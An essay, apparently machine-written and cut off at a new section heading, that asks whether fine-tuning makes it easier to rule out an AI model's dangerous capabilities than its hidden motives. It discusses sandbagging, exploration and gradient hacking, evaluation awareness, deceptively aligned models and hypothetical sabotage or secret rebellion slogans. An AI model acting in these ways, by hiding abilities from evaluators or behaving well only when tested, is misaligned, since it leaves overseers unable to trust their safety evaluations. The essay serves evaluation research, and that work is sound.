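# Whether optimization makes it easier to rule out an AI system's capabilities than its motives

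## Claims that a model cannot, and claims that it would not

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they release it. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and others look for dangerous inclinations, such as deceiving the people who run the model. When the tests find nothing, the developer would like to draw one of two conclusions. A *capability negative* is the claim that a model cannot do a given task, however people prompt it, equip it or fine-tune it (train it further) within a stated budget. A *motivational negative* is the claim that a model would not try to do a given thing in any situation of a stated range. Some AI safety researchers argue that capability negatives are easier to establish, because developers can use training to search for a hidden ability but have no comparable way to search for a hidden motive.

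Developers publish claims of both kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, credits it with capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons but not of novel ones. On hacking, the company sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". On motives, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. Anthropic was blunter in its sabotage risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, writing that it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage".

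These documents hedge their claims. "No indication" describes the result of a search, and readers still have to decide how strong that evidence is. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds its judgement about novel weapons "with some uncertainty". It also raises its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

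### What would refute each claim

Many small models cannot write working malware, though the strongest probably can. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI places both of those models at the "Critical" threshold on its own scale of cybersecurity capability. If a tester asks a small model for malware once and gets broken code, the model might still have succeeded with different wording, a hundred attempts, a compiler to check its output, or a few days of extra training on malware samples. The claim that the model cannot write malware is true only if all of these would fail.

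The claim that a model would not sabotage its developers' code is about one unchanged model in many different situations. The model might be fixing a routine bug, writing the software that will monitor its successor, or working overnight on files that no person will read, or it might find an email saying that the company plans to shut it down. The claim is false if the model deliberately inserts a flaw in any situation, so even ten thousand situations in which it writes honest code do not prove the claim.

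Both claims are therefore universal:

- Capability negative: for *every* method of prompting, equipping and training within the budget, the model fails at the task.
- Motivational negative: for *every* situation in the range, the model does not try to do the thing.

Philosophers reach the same form of claim from the ordinary meaning of "able". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe what they take to be machine-learning practitioners' working conception: a model is able to do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it does it reliably. Saying that a model cannot do something therefore means that it would not do it reliably under any background conditions. Reliability matters because a program that picks words at random will at some point print a correct proof, and nobody would say it can do mathematics.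 For harmful outputs such as hate speech, though, Harding and Sharadin allow that a single success may be enough to worry about.

The budget and the range are essential parts of these claims. With unlimited further training, a developer could probably teach almost any large model to write malware, so a claim that a model cannot do something would nearly always be false without a budget. A claim that a model would not commit sabotage, if it gave no range, would have to cover a case in which the developers themselves order the sabotage as a drill. Vague limits also make a claim hard to check. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees that a newer Anthropic model falls short of the company's threshold for novel biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.

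### What training does to a model

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces, and gives a score to every piece that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights and the model's overall design determine what it computes. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and design, and treat prompts, tools and the procedure for picking the next piece as background conditions. On that view, a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model from the one it started as. The capability negative is deliberately broader, and also covers whatever a given amount of training could turn the model into.

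Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. A formula measures the error, which is how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. For each weight, the computer works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually on a narrower task, and two forms matter here. In *supervised fine-tuning*, people supply examples of the desired output, and gradient descent makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs someone who can do the task, or at least a stock of good answers, while RL needs only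 a person or program that can recognise success.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger describes one test that uses supervised fine-tuning and one that uses RL. In the first, an evaluator writes multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons, splits them at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. In the second, the evaluator trains a model inside a sealed-off computing environment to start up rented cloud machines and train other models on them, then measures how often it succeeds.

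*Elicitation* is any attempt to get a model's best performance on a task, using methods such as fine-tuning, careful prompting, and adding tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) explains that its purpose is to put an upper bound on what the model will do once it is in use. A developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors that a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a test task resembling the real one, raises the model's score on that task as high as it can, and uses the score to estimate the harm. If even the highest score implies a harmless result, the developer can claim a capability negative, meaning that the model is not capable of harm by that measure.

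Elicitation has two gaps to close. The first is between the evaluators and a hostile user, who may prompt or retrain the model more cleverly than they did. Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill, in which a hundred full-time contractors trying to misuse a model probably outmatch the lone terrorists they stand in for. The second is between the model under test and the same model in use, where something in the input may trigger behaviour that never appeared in the test. For example, the model might be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and no number of evaluators can settle whether it is.

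Plain testing can badly underestimate what a model can do, even when nobody suspects sandbagging. Gwern, an independent writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, collected cases in which the prompt turned out to be responsible for a reported failure. On one benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's own paper had reported a score below chance. Better prompts raised it above 70%. Gwern concluded that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't, since the question is whether *any* prompt works. He compared the tester to a psychologist giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes her. The child is unlikely to do brilliantly by accident but could very easily fail on purpose.

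### Could it, and when would it try

Hubinger's essay also defines two terms that much of the later discussion relies on. A *capabilities evaluation* tests whether a model could do a task if it tried. His example is whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. An *alignment evaluation* tests under what circumstances a model would actually try to do something, for example whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

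Hubinger combines the two kinds of claim in a deliberately simple rule for deciding whether to train the next, larger model. If capability tests and the trend in their results show that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer trains it. If the model might be able to, the developer tests whether it would try, and goes ahead only if those tests give confidence that it would not. In 2023, Hubinger thought most models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers could rely mainly on capability tests for the time being. OpenAI's rating of its own models suggests that this is no longer true, at least for hacking.

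The definitions need only a thin sense of "trying", one that can apply to a mathematical function. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. As a rough behavioural test, they suggest that the output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if it gives 58 when 24 replaces 23, and still gives 57 when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to say 57 to everything fails the first half of the test, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Likewise, a wrong answer is no evidence that a model cannot add if the model was not trying to. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard every output on which the model was not trying and judge the ability on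 the rest.

Alignment evaluations are one kind of test that measures propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use that word for any systematic tendency of a model to produce particular behaviours, including flattery, social bias and aversion to risk. They point out that most current tests reduce a tendency to one summary score, which depends on the mix of situations the testers included. Such an average may be adequate for comparing two models' taste for risk, but it is the wrong measure for a claim that a model would not do something. A model that sabotages code in one of every hundred thousand situations has a nearly perfect average, even though the claim that it would not sabotage code is false.

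### What an empty search is worth

Evaluators cannot try every prompt, training run or situation, so they search some of them and, if they find nothing, infer that there is nothing to find. A failed search is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found the thing if it were there. A look around a kitchen can rule out an elephant but not a particular ant, because the ant would be easy to miss.

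Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, uses unicorns to show how failing to find something can be evidence that it doesn't exist. People have explored most of the world's land, so he guesses a 99% chance that somebody would have found unicorns if they existed. The probability of finding none is then 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they don't, so finding none is strong evidence against them. Ecologists face the same problem when a survey fails to find a rare or invasive species. *Calculating the probability of absence using the Credible Interval Value* (2011) asks how probable it is that the species was truly absent, and notes that calculating this requires accepting a Bayesian view of probability, in which probabilities express degrees of belief and evidence revises them.

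Two quantities go into the calculation for an AI model. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the ability exists. Let *m* be the *miss rate*, the chance that the search finds nothing although there is something to find. Assume also that the search never reports an ability that is not there. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the ability exists after all, given that the search came up empty:

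P(exists | nothing found) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that evaluators start with a 30% suspicion that a model can write working malware. If their search misses 5% of the time, the top of the fraction is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the bottom is 0.015 + 0.70 = 0.715. The suspicion falls to about 2%. If the search misses 70% of the time, the same sum gives 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%. The evaluators did their work and found nothing in both cases, and in the second they have hardly moved. The starting suspicion matters too:

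| Suspicion before the search | After an empty search that misses 5% of the time | After an empty search that misses 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 30% | 2% | 23% |
| 60% | 7% | 51% |

A low final risk estimate can come from a good search or from a low initial suspicion, and published risk ratings do not always show which.

The miss rate of a very simple search can be calculated exactly. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes a model's accuracy, which is its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, from its capability, which is whether any response it can realistically generate is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. If a model writes working malware once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts miss the ability 90% of the time, and reducing the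 miss rate to 5% takes about three thousand attempts.

That sum depends on the attempts being independent. Ten independent searches that each miss 70% of the time would together miss less than 3% of the time, but ten searches with a common blind spot may catch little more than one would. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could create such a blind spot, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass all ten for the same reason. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. Those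 cases are direct evidence that the miss rate was above zero, but they do not establish how high it was.

Uncertainty about the miss rate also weakens the evidence from an empty search. In the earlier example, the initial suspicion was 30% and the search missed 5% of the time. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the search could not have found anything, the average miss rate rises to 14.5%, and the suspicion left after an empty search rises from about 2% to about 6%. Most of that remaining suspicion comes from the possibility that the search never worked.

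Whether abilities are easier to rule out than motives then depends on two miss rates. One is the chance that elicitation fails to bring out an ability the model has. The other is the chance that a search through situations never reaches one in which the model would misbehave. How well evaluators can measure each rate matters just as much.

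## The asymmetry argument, premise by premise

The argument that developers can rule out abilities more easily than motives began as a footnote in a 2023 post by Evan Hubinger about safety testing. The post discussed OpenAI's report on GPT-4, including a test of whether the model could copy itself to other computers and keep running. Hubinger liked such tests as a measure of ability but doubted that they would ever work as a measure of alignment. His footnote, which he quotes in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, explains why. A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other aim. Hubinger thought it would be "quite tricky" for such a model to hide an ability while evaluators fine-tuned it on that ability, but "quite easy" for it to look aligned.

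The difference comes from what training penalises. If evaluators fine-tune the deceptive model on exam questions about biological weapons, each deliberately wrong answer adds to the error, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights until the answers improve. If they instead fine-tune it on examples of honest conduct, the error is low from the start because the model already acts honestly in training, and gradient descent has almost nothing to correct.

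Hubinger's follow-up post names the assumption behind each main kind of test. Questioning a model without fine-tuning works only if the model is not gaming the test. Fine-tuning by RL works only if the model is not *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward, so that training has nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning works only if the model is not *gradient hacking*, which means influencing how its own weights change. Hubinger expects models to be incapable of gradient hacking until they are far beyond human ability, unless developers give them something like direct access to their own weights.

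Both kinds of fine-tuning test measure what a model can do after training on the task, so neither measures how likely it is to do the task unprompted. That left Hubinger without a behavioural test of motives that he trusted. He hoped instead for tests of how well developers understand a model's internal workings. He had named an assumption for every other kind of test, but for this one he put three question marks.

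### Checkable tasks and the spy

In July 2023, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stated the capability half of the argument as a hypothesis he called "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". His hypothesis was that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether the task was done, then they can use existing training techniques to get the model to do it.

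His example came from the researcher Carl Shulman. You have a computer that you don't know how to hack, and only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen. The hypothesis is that a certain model could make the banana appear but would rather do anything else. If that is true, you can probably train the model to put the banana on the screen.

Hacking that computer is a *checkable task*, meaning that the evaluators can recognise success even if they can't do the task themselves. Carlsmith also proposed a weaker hypothesis about *performable tasks*, which the evaluators can do and therefore demonstrate. Performable tasks allow supervised fine-tuning, whereas RL on a task that people can only check has nothing to reward until the model succeeds. Carlsmith notes that people can already do many of the steps a model might take to copy itself and survive on rented computers,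 so the weaker hypothesis is enough for tests of that ability.

A check is only useful if a model cannot pass it by faking. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test *sound* when every output that passes meets the intended goal, and Carlsmith requires something similar of a checkable task. One reader of his post objected that a clever enough model might produce fakes more convincing than real solutions, which would leave few tasks checkable. But faking matters less when evaluators are looking for a dangerous capability. If they ask a model to hack a computer and turn its screen green, and it deliberately fails by leaving one pixel unchanged, they have still learned that it can hack.

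The main argument for the hypothesis is that the knowledge is already in the model and training only has to bring it out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered Shulman the counterexample of a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The spy has to deliver real research to keep his job, but he keeps passing secrets to the other side. Shulman answered that the spies' job was not sabotage. He added that nobody had wired the supervisors' praise into a spy's nervous system, randomly varied his behaviour slightly, and strengthened whatever helped the project. The spies cooperated because it suited motives they already had, which nobody was rebuilding.

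Shulman's answer is good if the worry is that the spy will hide his skill. But the example also illustrates the asymmetry, because the project's managers could see from the spy's work that he was a capable physicist, yet they were wrong about whom he was working for. The answer also assumes that the spy sometimes helps the project, if only by accident, since otherwise the supervisors would have nothing to strengthen.

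Carlsmith saw this difficulty and said he was unsure whether his hypothesis was true. After talking to other researchers, he described a reason a model might avoid sandbagging. If it fails on purpose at a task that people secretly know how to do, they can train it on correct examples, which may also change its motives. A cautious model would therefore sandbag only on tasks it is sure people cannot do, and it may struggle to tell which those are, especially if other AI systems are helping people. As Carlsmith points out, the sandbagging would then stop because of the model's uncertainty rather than the power of training.

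Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, imagined a model with a secret slogan that tells other copies of itself to rebel. Developers could check a suspected slogan by showing it to another copy and watching what happens. But the model can be nearly certain that no person knows the slogan, and it can avoid ever writing it. Nobody has shown that a real model has such a slogan, and it is unclear whether this case should count as sandbagging or simply as a very hard guessing problem.

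### The argument in steps

With the two halves put together, the argument has five premises:

1. If a model can do a dangerous task, the ability is already in its weights or only a little training away.
2. Where evaluators can score success at the task, gradient descent moves the model towards success.
3. So if strong training does not produce success, that is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.
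4. Training a model to behave well in a situation changes what it would do there, and does not reveal what it would have done otherwise.
5. Evaluators have no other search of similar power for situations that the model has not yet met.

The conclusion is that the same effort gives evaluators a stronger capability negative than motivational negative.

The premise about training for good behaviour follows almost directly from the scope of the two negatives. A capability negative covers what a model could do after further training, whereas a motivational negative covers only the model as it is. Suppose developers fear that their model would leak customers' records if it found evidence of fraud, so they invent a hundred fraud cases and train it until it doesn't leak the records in any of them. They still don't know whether the original model would have leaked them. They will release the retrained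 model, and they know little about how it would behave when the evidence of fraud looks unlike anything in their hundred cases.

The developers could have run the original model on the fraud cases before training it. That would have been a fair test of its motives, but only in situations somebody had thought of. The argument therefore needs its last premise, that no other search covers the remaining situations. This is an empirical claim about evaluators' tools, and better tools could make it false. The claims that gradient descent moves a model towards success and that its failure is informative are also empirical, and researchers have tested them by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

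Carlsmith's hypothesis suggests an objection to the last premise. If training can extract any checkable knowledge, developers could train a model to report the circumstances in which it would seize power, then check its reports by creating those circumstances. That would turn a question about motives into a test of ability. Carlsmith doubts that it would work on a deceptive model, because people don't know the answer and so have no correct examples to train on, and a model planning to misbehave would have strong reason to hide its plans. He adds that some of the circumstances, such as a real chance to disempower humanity, are hard to create.

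### A better negative can still be a poor one

The conclusion is comparative, so someone could accept it and still distrust every capability negative that a developer publishes. Suppose evaluators begin with a 30% suspicion that a model has a hidden ability and a 30% suspicion that it has a hidden motive. Their search would miss the ability, if it exists, 20% of the time and the motive 60% of the time. After finding nothing, they should still put the chance of the ability at about 8% and the chance of the motive at about 20%. The capability negative is better supported, but most people would consider an 8% chance that a model can help someone build a weapon far too high.

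*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists, among the field's open problems, how to prove that a model lacks an ability without testing it on every possible input. It also raises the problem of how evaluators can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but that nobody has prompted correctly. Fine-tuning helps with both problems but doesn't solve them, because a hundred training runs that fail to bring out an ability are better evidence that the model lacks it than a hundred failed prompts, but still not proof.

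"The same effort" also needs some care, because broader negative claims are harder to establish. A developer can easily check that a model does not insert a flaw into one file when given one instruction, by running it many times. It is much harder to rule out every way of teaching the model to write malware with a budget of a million dollars. The asymmetry is plausible for the broad claims that developers most want to make, such as that a model would not sabotage their work in any normal use, but it does not hold for every pair of claims.

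### What "capable" has to mean

A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected to the first step of the hypothesis, complaining that papers of the time called a model capable of a task if a little fine-tuning could get it to do the task. Under that definition, the hypothesis is a tautology, because it reduces to the claim that training can get a model to do whatever a little fine-tuning can get it to do.

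The same problem affects the premise that failed training is evidence of inability. Suppose a week of fine-tuning fails to get a model to hack, but a month after its release the model hacks into a bank. By the fine-tuning definition, the model was incapable of hacking when the evaluators tested it, so their finding was correct but protected nobody. The premise is useful only if "capable" covers abilities that a training run could fail to bring out.

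Another reader replied with a definition that allows for this. A model that cannot gradient hack is "capable" of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on at most a thousand demonstrations, written by people who know how to do the task but have not tailored the examples to that model. These people and their examples are hypothetical, so a model can be capable of something that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. A model that might gradient hack, and that behaves as if it has goals, is capable of a task if it would do the task when that served those goals. People "can get" a model to do something if they could manage it with a large budget, such as 1% of the cost of the model's original training.

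With these definitions, Carlsmith's hypothesis is no longer a tautology and could easily turn out to be false. It predicts that whenever a thousand good demonstrations would be enough, developers who have none can still succeed by spending 1% of the original training cost.

The definition based on demonstrations works poorly when a capability depends on knowing a secret. Any model could learn the rebellion slogan from a thousand demonstrations of saying it, so every model would count as capable. The definition based on goals gives a better answer, since only a model that already knows the slogan would say it when it had a reason to. However, evaluators who use that definition need some idea of the model's goals, which are among the things they are trying to find out.

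### A thousand dollars, a million dollars, and 2033

The commenter who raised the tautology objection also listed seven cases in which evaluators declare a model incapable and someone later gets it to do the task. The two readers applied the reply's definitions to these cases and reached the verdicts below.

| What failed | What worked later | Does this refute Carlsmith's hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
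| Some hours of writing prompts | The same number of hours, with a better idea for a prompt | No |
| Many techniques, including fine-tuning | The same techniques in someone else's hands | Depends on the details |
| $1,000 of fine-tuning: 50% success | $1 million of fine-tuning on a larger dataset: 95% | No |
| $1,000 of fine-tuning: 50% success | $1,000 of fine-tuning on better examples: 95% | Probably, if the failed attempt was a serious one |
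| The techniques of 2023, applied to GPT-4 | The techniques of 2033, with the same data and similar computing power | Depends on how much effort went into both attempts |
| Existing techniques | Advice from a human expert, added to the prompt | No |
| Existing techniques | Advice from another AI system, added to the prompt | No |

In the third case, the model cost $100 million to train, so the million-dollar run is the 1% that the reply allows. The evaluators stopped too early, and the hypothesis is not refuted. Their finding that the model lacked the capability may also hold, if they had stated a budget of $1,000 and a pass mark of 95%. The pass mark matters as much as the budget here, because a hacking tool that worked half the time would still be very useful to a criminal.

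The better-examples case is a bigger problem for evaluators, because the later attempt costs no more than the earlier one. A capability negative with a budget of $1,000 covers every way of spending $1,000, including on examples the evaluators did not think to collect. They can spend the whole budget, find nothing, and still be wrong about what $1,000 could achieve. But the commenter's case does show why the negative is not a tautology, since the negative covers more training runs than anyone has carried out.

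The re-test in 2033 raises the same problem for knowledge that nobody has yet. According to the reply, the case would mean little if both attempts used little compute, since low-effort attempts often fail and ten years of experience would obviously help. If both attempts used 1% of the original training compute, the later run may have taught GPT-4 something new, in which case GPT-4 could not have used that ability in a bid for power in 2023, however much it wanted to.

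This is a fair answer if the worry is a model acting on its own, but it offers little reassurance if the weights are public, because a criminal in 2033 can apply that year's techniques to them. Redwood Research doubts that any testing team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests that developers forecast improvements in technique and repeat their tests as the techniques arrive, which only helps if the model is still on their own secure servers. A finding that published weights lack a capability should therefore include a date.

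The cost also grows with the number of abilities. Spending one per cent of the original training cost on each dangerous ability is affordable for one ability, or for ten. If a thousand abilities each need their own attempt, the total is ten times the cost of training the model, or $1 billion in the commenter's example. The reply suggested choosing ten abilities at random, making a serious effort on each, and hoping that this trains out sandbagging in general. That might work if sandbagging is a single habit, but if a model holds back on only one crucial task, the random selection could miss it.

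### Success if the model tried

This exchange stems from a disagreement about what an ability is. *Position* (2025), a conference paper, criticizes most evaluations for treating a score as a measurement of capability without defining capability. What a failed training run proves depends on which of several definitions is used.

The philosophers Harding (Stanford) and Sharadin (University of Hong Kong) build their account of capability on an old idea in philosophy: someone can do a thing if they would succeed when they tried. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this as the philosophical account of capability. The analysis resembles the reply's goal-based definition, but it does not require the model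 to have goals and does not involve a training run.

The word "if" rules out lucky or irrelevant successes. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who seems able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He sorts them by how worn they look, and the forgeries in front of him happen to be the worn ones. Language models do similar things. Harding and Sharadin's examples include BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by noticing how many words they shared. Its performance fell when researchers wrote sentences for which this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

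Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is strong if the fine-tuning cost very little compared with the original training. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the computing power needed, which makes the phrase "only a little training away" somewhat more precise. In the commenter's example, a success after $1,000 of fine-tuning, 0.001% of the original cost, would suggest that the ability was there all along, while a success after $1 million would make it more plausible that the model had just learned it.

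Harding and Sharadin's analysis also supports the premise that dangerous abilities are already in the weights, at least where developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often do this using RL with a grader that imitates people's preferences between answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, but not what happens when it tries. The training changes the weights relatively little, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and the right prompt often gets round it, so a model's refusal is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

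They admit that one imaginary case is difficult. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability, but it might still succeed if it tried. Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about a woman who can dance, but who gets so nervous when she tries that she flails. A claim that a model lacks a capability avoids the puzzle if it states a budget. If $1,000 of further training would bring the hate speech back, the claim that the model cannot produce it within that budget is false.

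Evaluators who adopt the definition still have to tell when a model is trying. Harding and Sharadin's test is to vary the task and then the wording, but a model can pass it while deliberately giving wrong answers. A model that secretly works out every sum correctly and then adds one would look like a model that tries to add and fails, because it would give 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34 however anyone phrased the question. An evaluator would soon notice such a regular mistake, but a model that copied a weaker model's errors would be much harder to catch. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot always show whether a model is trying, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal workings.

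Other definitions don't consider whether the model is trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which asks whether RL gives models new reasoning skills or sharpens existing ones, classifies tasks by how likely the model is to solve them in a single attempt. If 128 attempts produce no success, the true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and the paper treats a solution as effectively impossible. That threshold is reasonable for studying mathematics problems but would be reckless for malware, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time produces about twenty working programs in a thousand attempts. The classification also depends on what the model does when asked, so a model that sandbagged all 128 attempts would count as incapable.

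*From Grind to Grasp* defines capability as the targets that a system can reach within given limits on its work and its input. A change of input that makes a target easier to reach counts as *assistance*, which is separate from what the system already has stored. On that view, the expert's advice in the commenter's sixth case is assistance, whereas fine-tuning changes the system itself. Redwood Research's essay takes an even more pragmatic approach. Lacking a precise way to separate skills from propensities, it defines a capability as the upper limit on harm that elicitation produces. This limit does not describe what is inside the model. Events can prove it wrong whatever happened during fine-tuning, as when a model breaks into a bank after its evaluators put its limit at zero break-ins.

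If "capable" means roughly that the model would succeed if it tried, the premise that abilities are in the weights or close by is no longer true by definition, and some abilities may not fit it. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns while it works by updating an internal memory rather than its weights. Such a model might learn for days at a time in training but be able to keep learning for a month once in use. Known methods for training such models work poorly over very long stretches of work, so evaluators might be unable to train the model to show its month-long learning even though it has that ability. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* adds that reasoning models might be hard to fine-tune even when they are hiding nothing.

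The premise is therefore safest for tasks that a model can finish in one session, such as answering a question about a toxin or writing a short program. It is weaker for a model that spends weeks inside a company's computer systems, because the model may learn how to break into them from passwords it reads after the test. No amount of training during the test would reveal an ability that depends on those passwords.

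## How fine-tuning searches for an ability

The asymmetry argument rests on the assumption that gradient descent moves a model towards success on any task evaluators can score. How strongly it does so depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can train a model towards an answer it would almost never write on its own, whereas RL can only strengthen answers the model has already produced.

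### A one-in-a-billion answer

Take a question with one correct answer, and let *p* now stand for the probability that the model gives that answer in a single attempt. The *gradient* of *p*, written ∇*p*, lists how fast *p* would change as each weight rises. Supervised fine-tuning raises the logarithm of *p*. RL with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else raises *p* itself, because the average reward is simply the success rate. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two gradients:

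- Supervised fine-tuning follows ∇ log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*.
- RL follows, on average, ∇*p* = *p* × ∇ log *p*.

Supervised fine-tuning and RL push the weights in the same direction, but the average RL push is *p* times as large, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, which is the score of the correct answer, and turns scores into probabilities with a softmax. Supervised fine-tuning increases log *p*, which changes with the weight at a rate of 1 − *p*. RL increases *p* itself, which changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is one in a billion, the supervised rate is almost exactly 1, the highest it can be, while the RL rate is about one billionth.

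Supervised fine-tuning can do this because a language model writes one piece of text at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each piece separately, with the expert's earlier pieces already in place. An answer of nine pieces, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of one in a billion, and in RL the model has to get all nine right in a row before it gets any reward.

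The RL gradient above is an average over every attempt the model might make, but it can only be estimated from the attempts the model does make. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, about 999 of every 1,000 training runs with a million attempts would contain no successes. In those runs, the usual estimate is exactly zero and the weights don't change. An even chance of at least one success takes about 700 million attempts.

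Some RL methods give rare successes more weight. GRPO, a widely used one, divides each reward by how much the rewards vary on that question. From the formulas that Tajwar and colleagues give, one can work out the average push of each method as a multiple of the supervised gradient:

| Chance of the correct answer | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Plain RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
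| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.000000001 |

The paper's method, MaxRL, averages over only the successful attempts, so one success in a million counts in full, but it still does nothing if there are no successes. The paper also compares two kinds of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Supervised training uses the correct label, while plain RL uses only whether the program's guess was right. Supervised training improved steadily, but plain RL started with a low success rate and made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per picture.

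This makes RL good at finding some abilities and hopeless at finding others. If a model writes working malware once in a thousand attempts, a million attempts contain about a thousand successes, enough to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in harder conditions, in which a model with 14 billion weights was trained to fix real software bugs. After 146 training steps, the average reward was still about 0.18, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. It had only about 280 bugs to practise on. The reward also came at the end of each attempt, so it didn't show which of roughly ten commands had mattered.

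A stalled run does not show that RL can't teach the ability, either. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a list of connections that formed a star, with ten arms of ten points each, and asked for the route from the centre to the tip of one arm. The model never found it, and its success rate stayed at zero under four RL methods, including three that were state of the art for rare rewards. All four methods worked on a star with three arms of three points each, where the model began with about 20% success.

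Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of stars with five arms of five points, and the model learned to solve the ten-armed ones through ordinary RL. Stars with only two arms did not help, because the model learned to try two routes and then answer. An evaluator who had stopped after the four failures would have concluded that the model could not learn the task, when it only needed the right easier exercises.

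### Which tasks allow which training

Whether evaluators can use the stronger signal depends on what people can do themselves. Besides the tasks described earlier, which people can perform or check, there are some where nobody can recognise success.

| Kind of task | Example | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Performable | Answering virology questions that experts have already answered | Demonstrations, and RL too if someone can check the answers |
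| Checkable but not performable | Finding an unknown flaw in an operating system and taking over a test machine with it | RL, once the model has succeeded at least once |
| Uncheckable | Designing a new pathogen that would spread as intended | None for the task itself, only for easier or harmless substitutes |

Evaluators can't check whether a model has succeeded at some of the most dangerous tasks, because the check itself would cause a catastrophe. They can ask experts to grade a plan on paper, but then training rewards whatever the experts like. In Redwood Research's essay on elicitation, Joshua Clymer warns that training may teach a model to exploit its graders' mistakes instead of bringing out its ability. He thinks this might become a problem only when models are far beyond human level, since a person can spend a week judging something a model produced in five minutes.

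Some tasks can also be performed in principle but not in practice. Reasoning models write out very long chains of working before they answer, and paying people to write thousands of them would cost too much. In Redwood Research's analysis of sandbagging, Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny suggest ways to manage with less human work. People could write a few good passages of reasoning and insert them into the model's own, or show the model how to break a long job into parts. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, developers could use the answer to generate working that reaches it, although that working might not be a good way to find the answer without already knowing it.

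### What demonstrations guarantee

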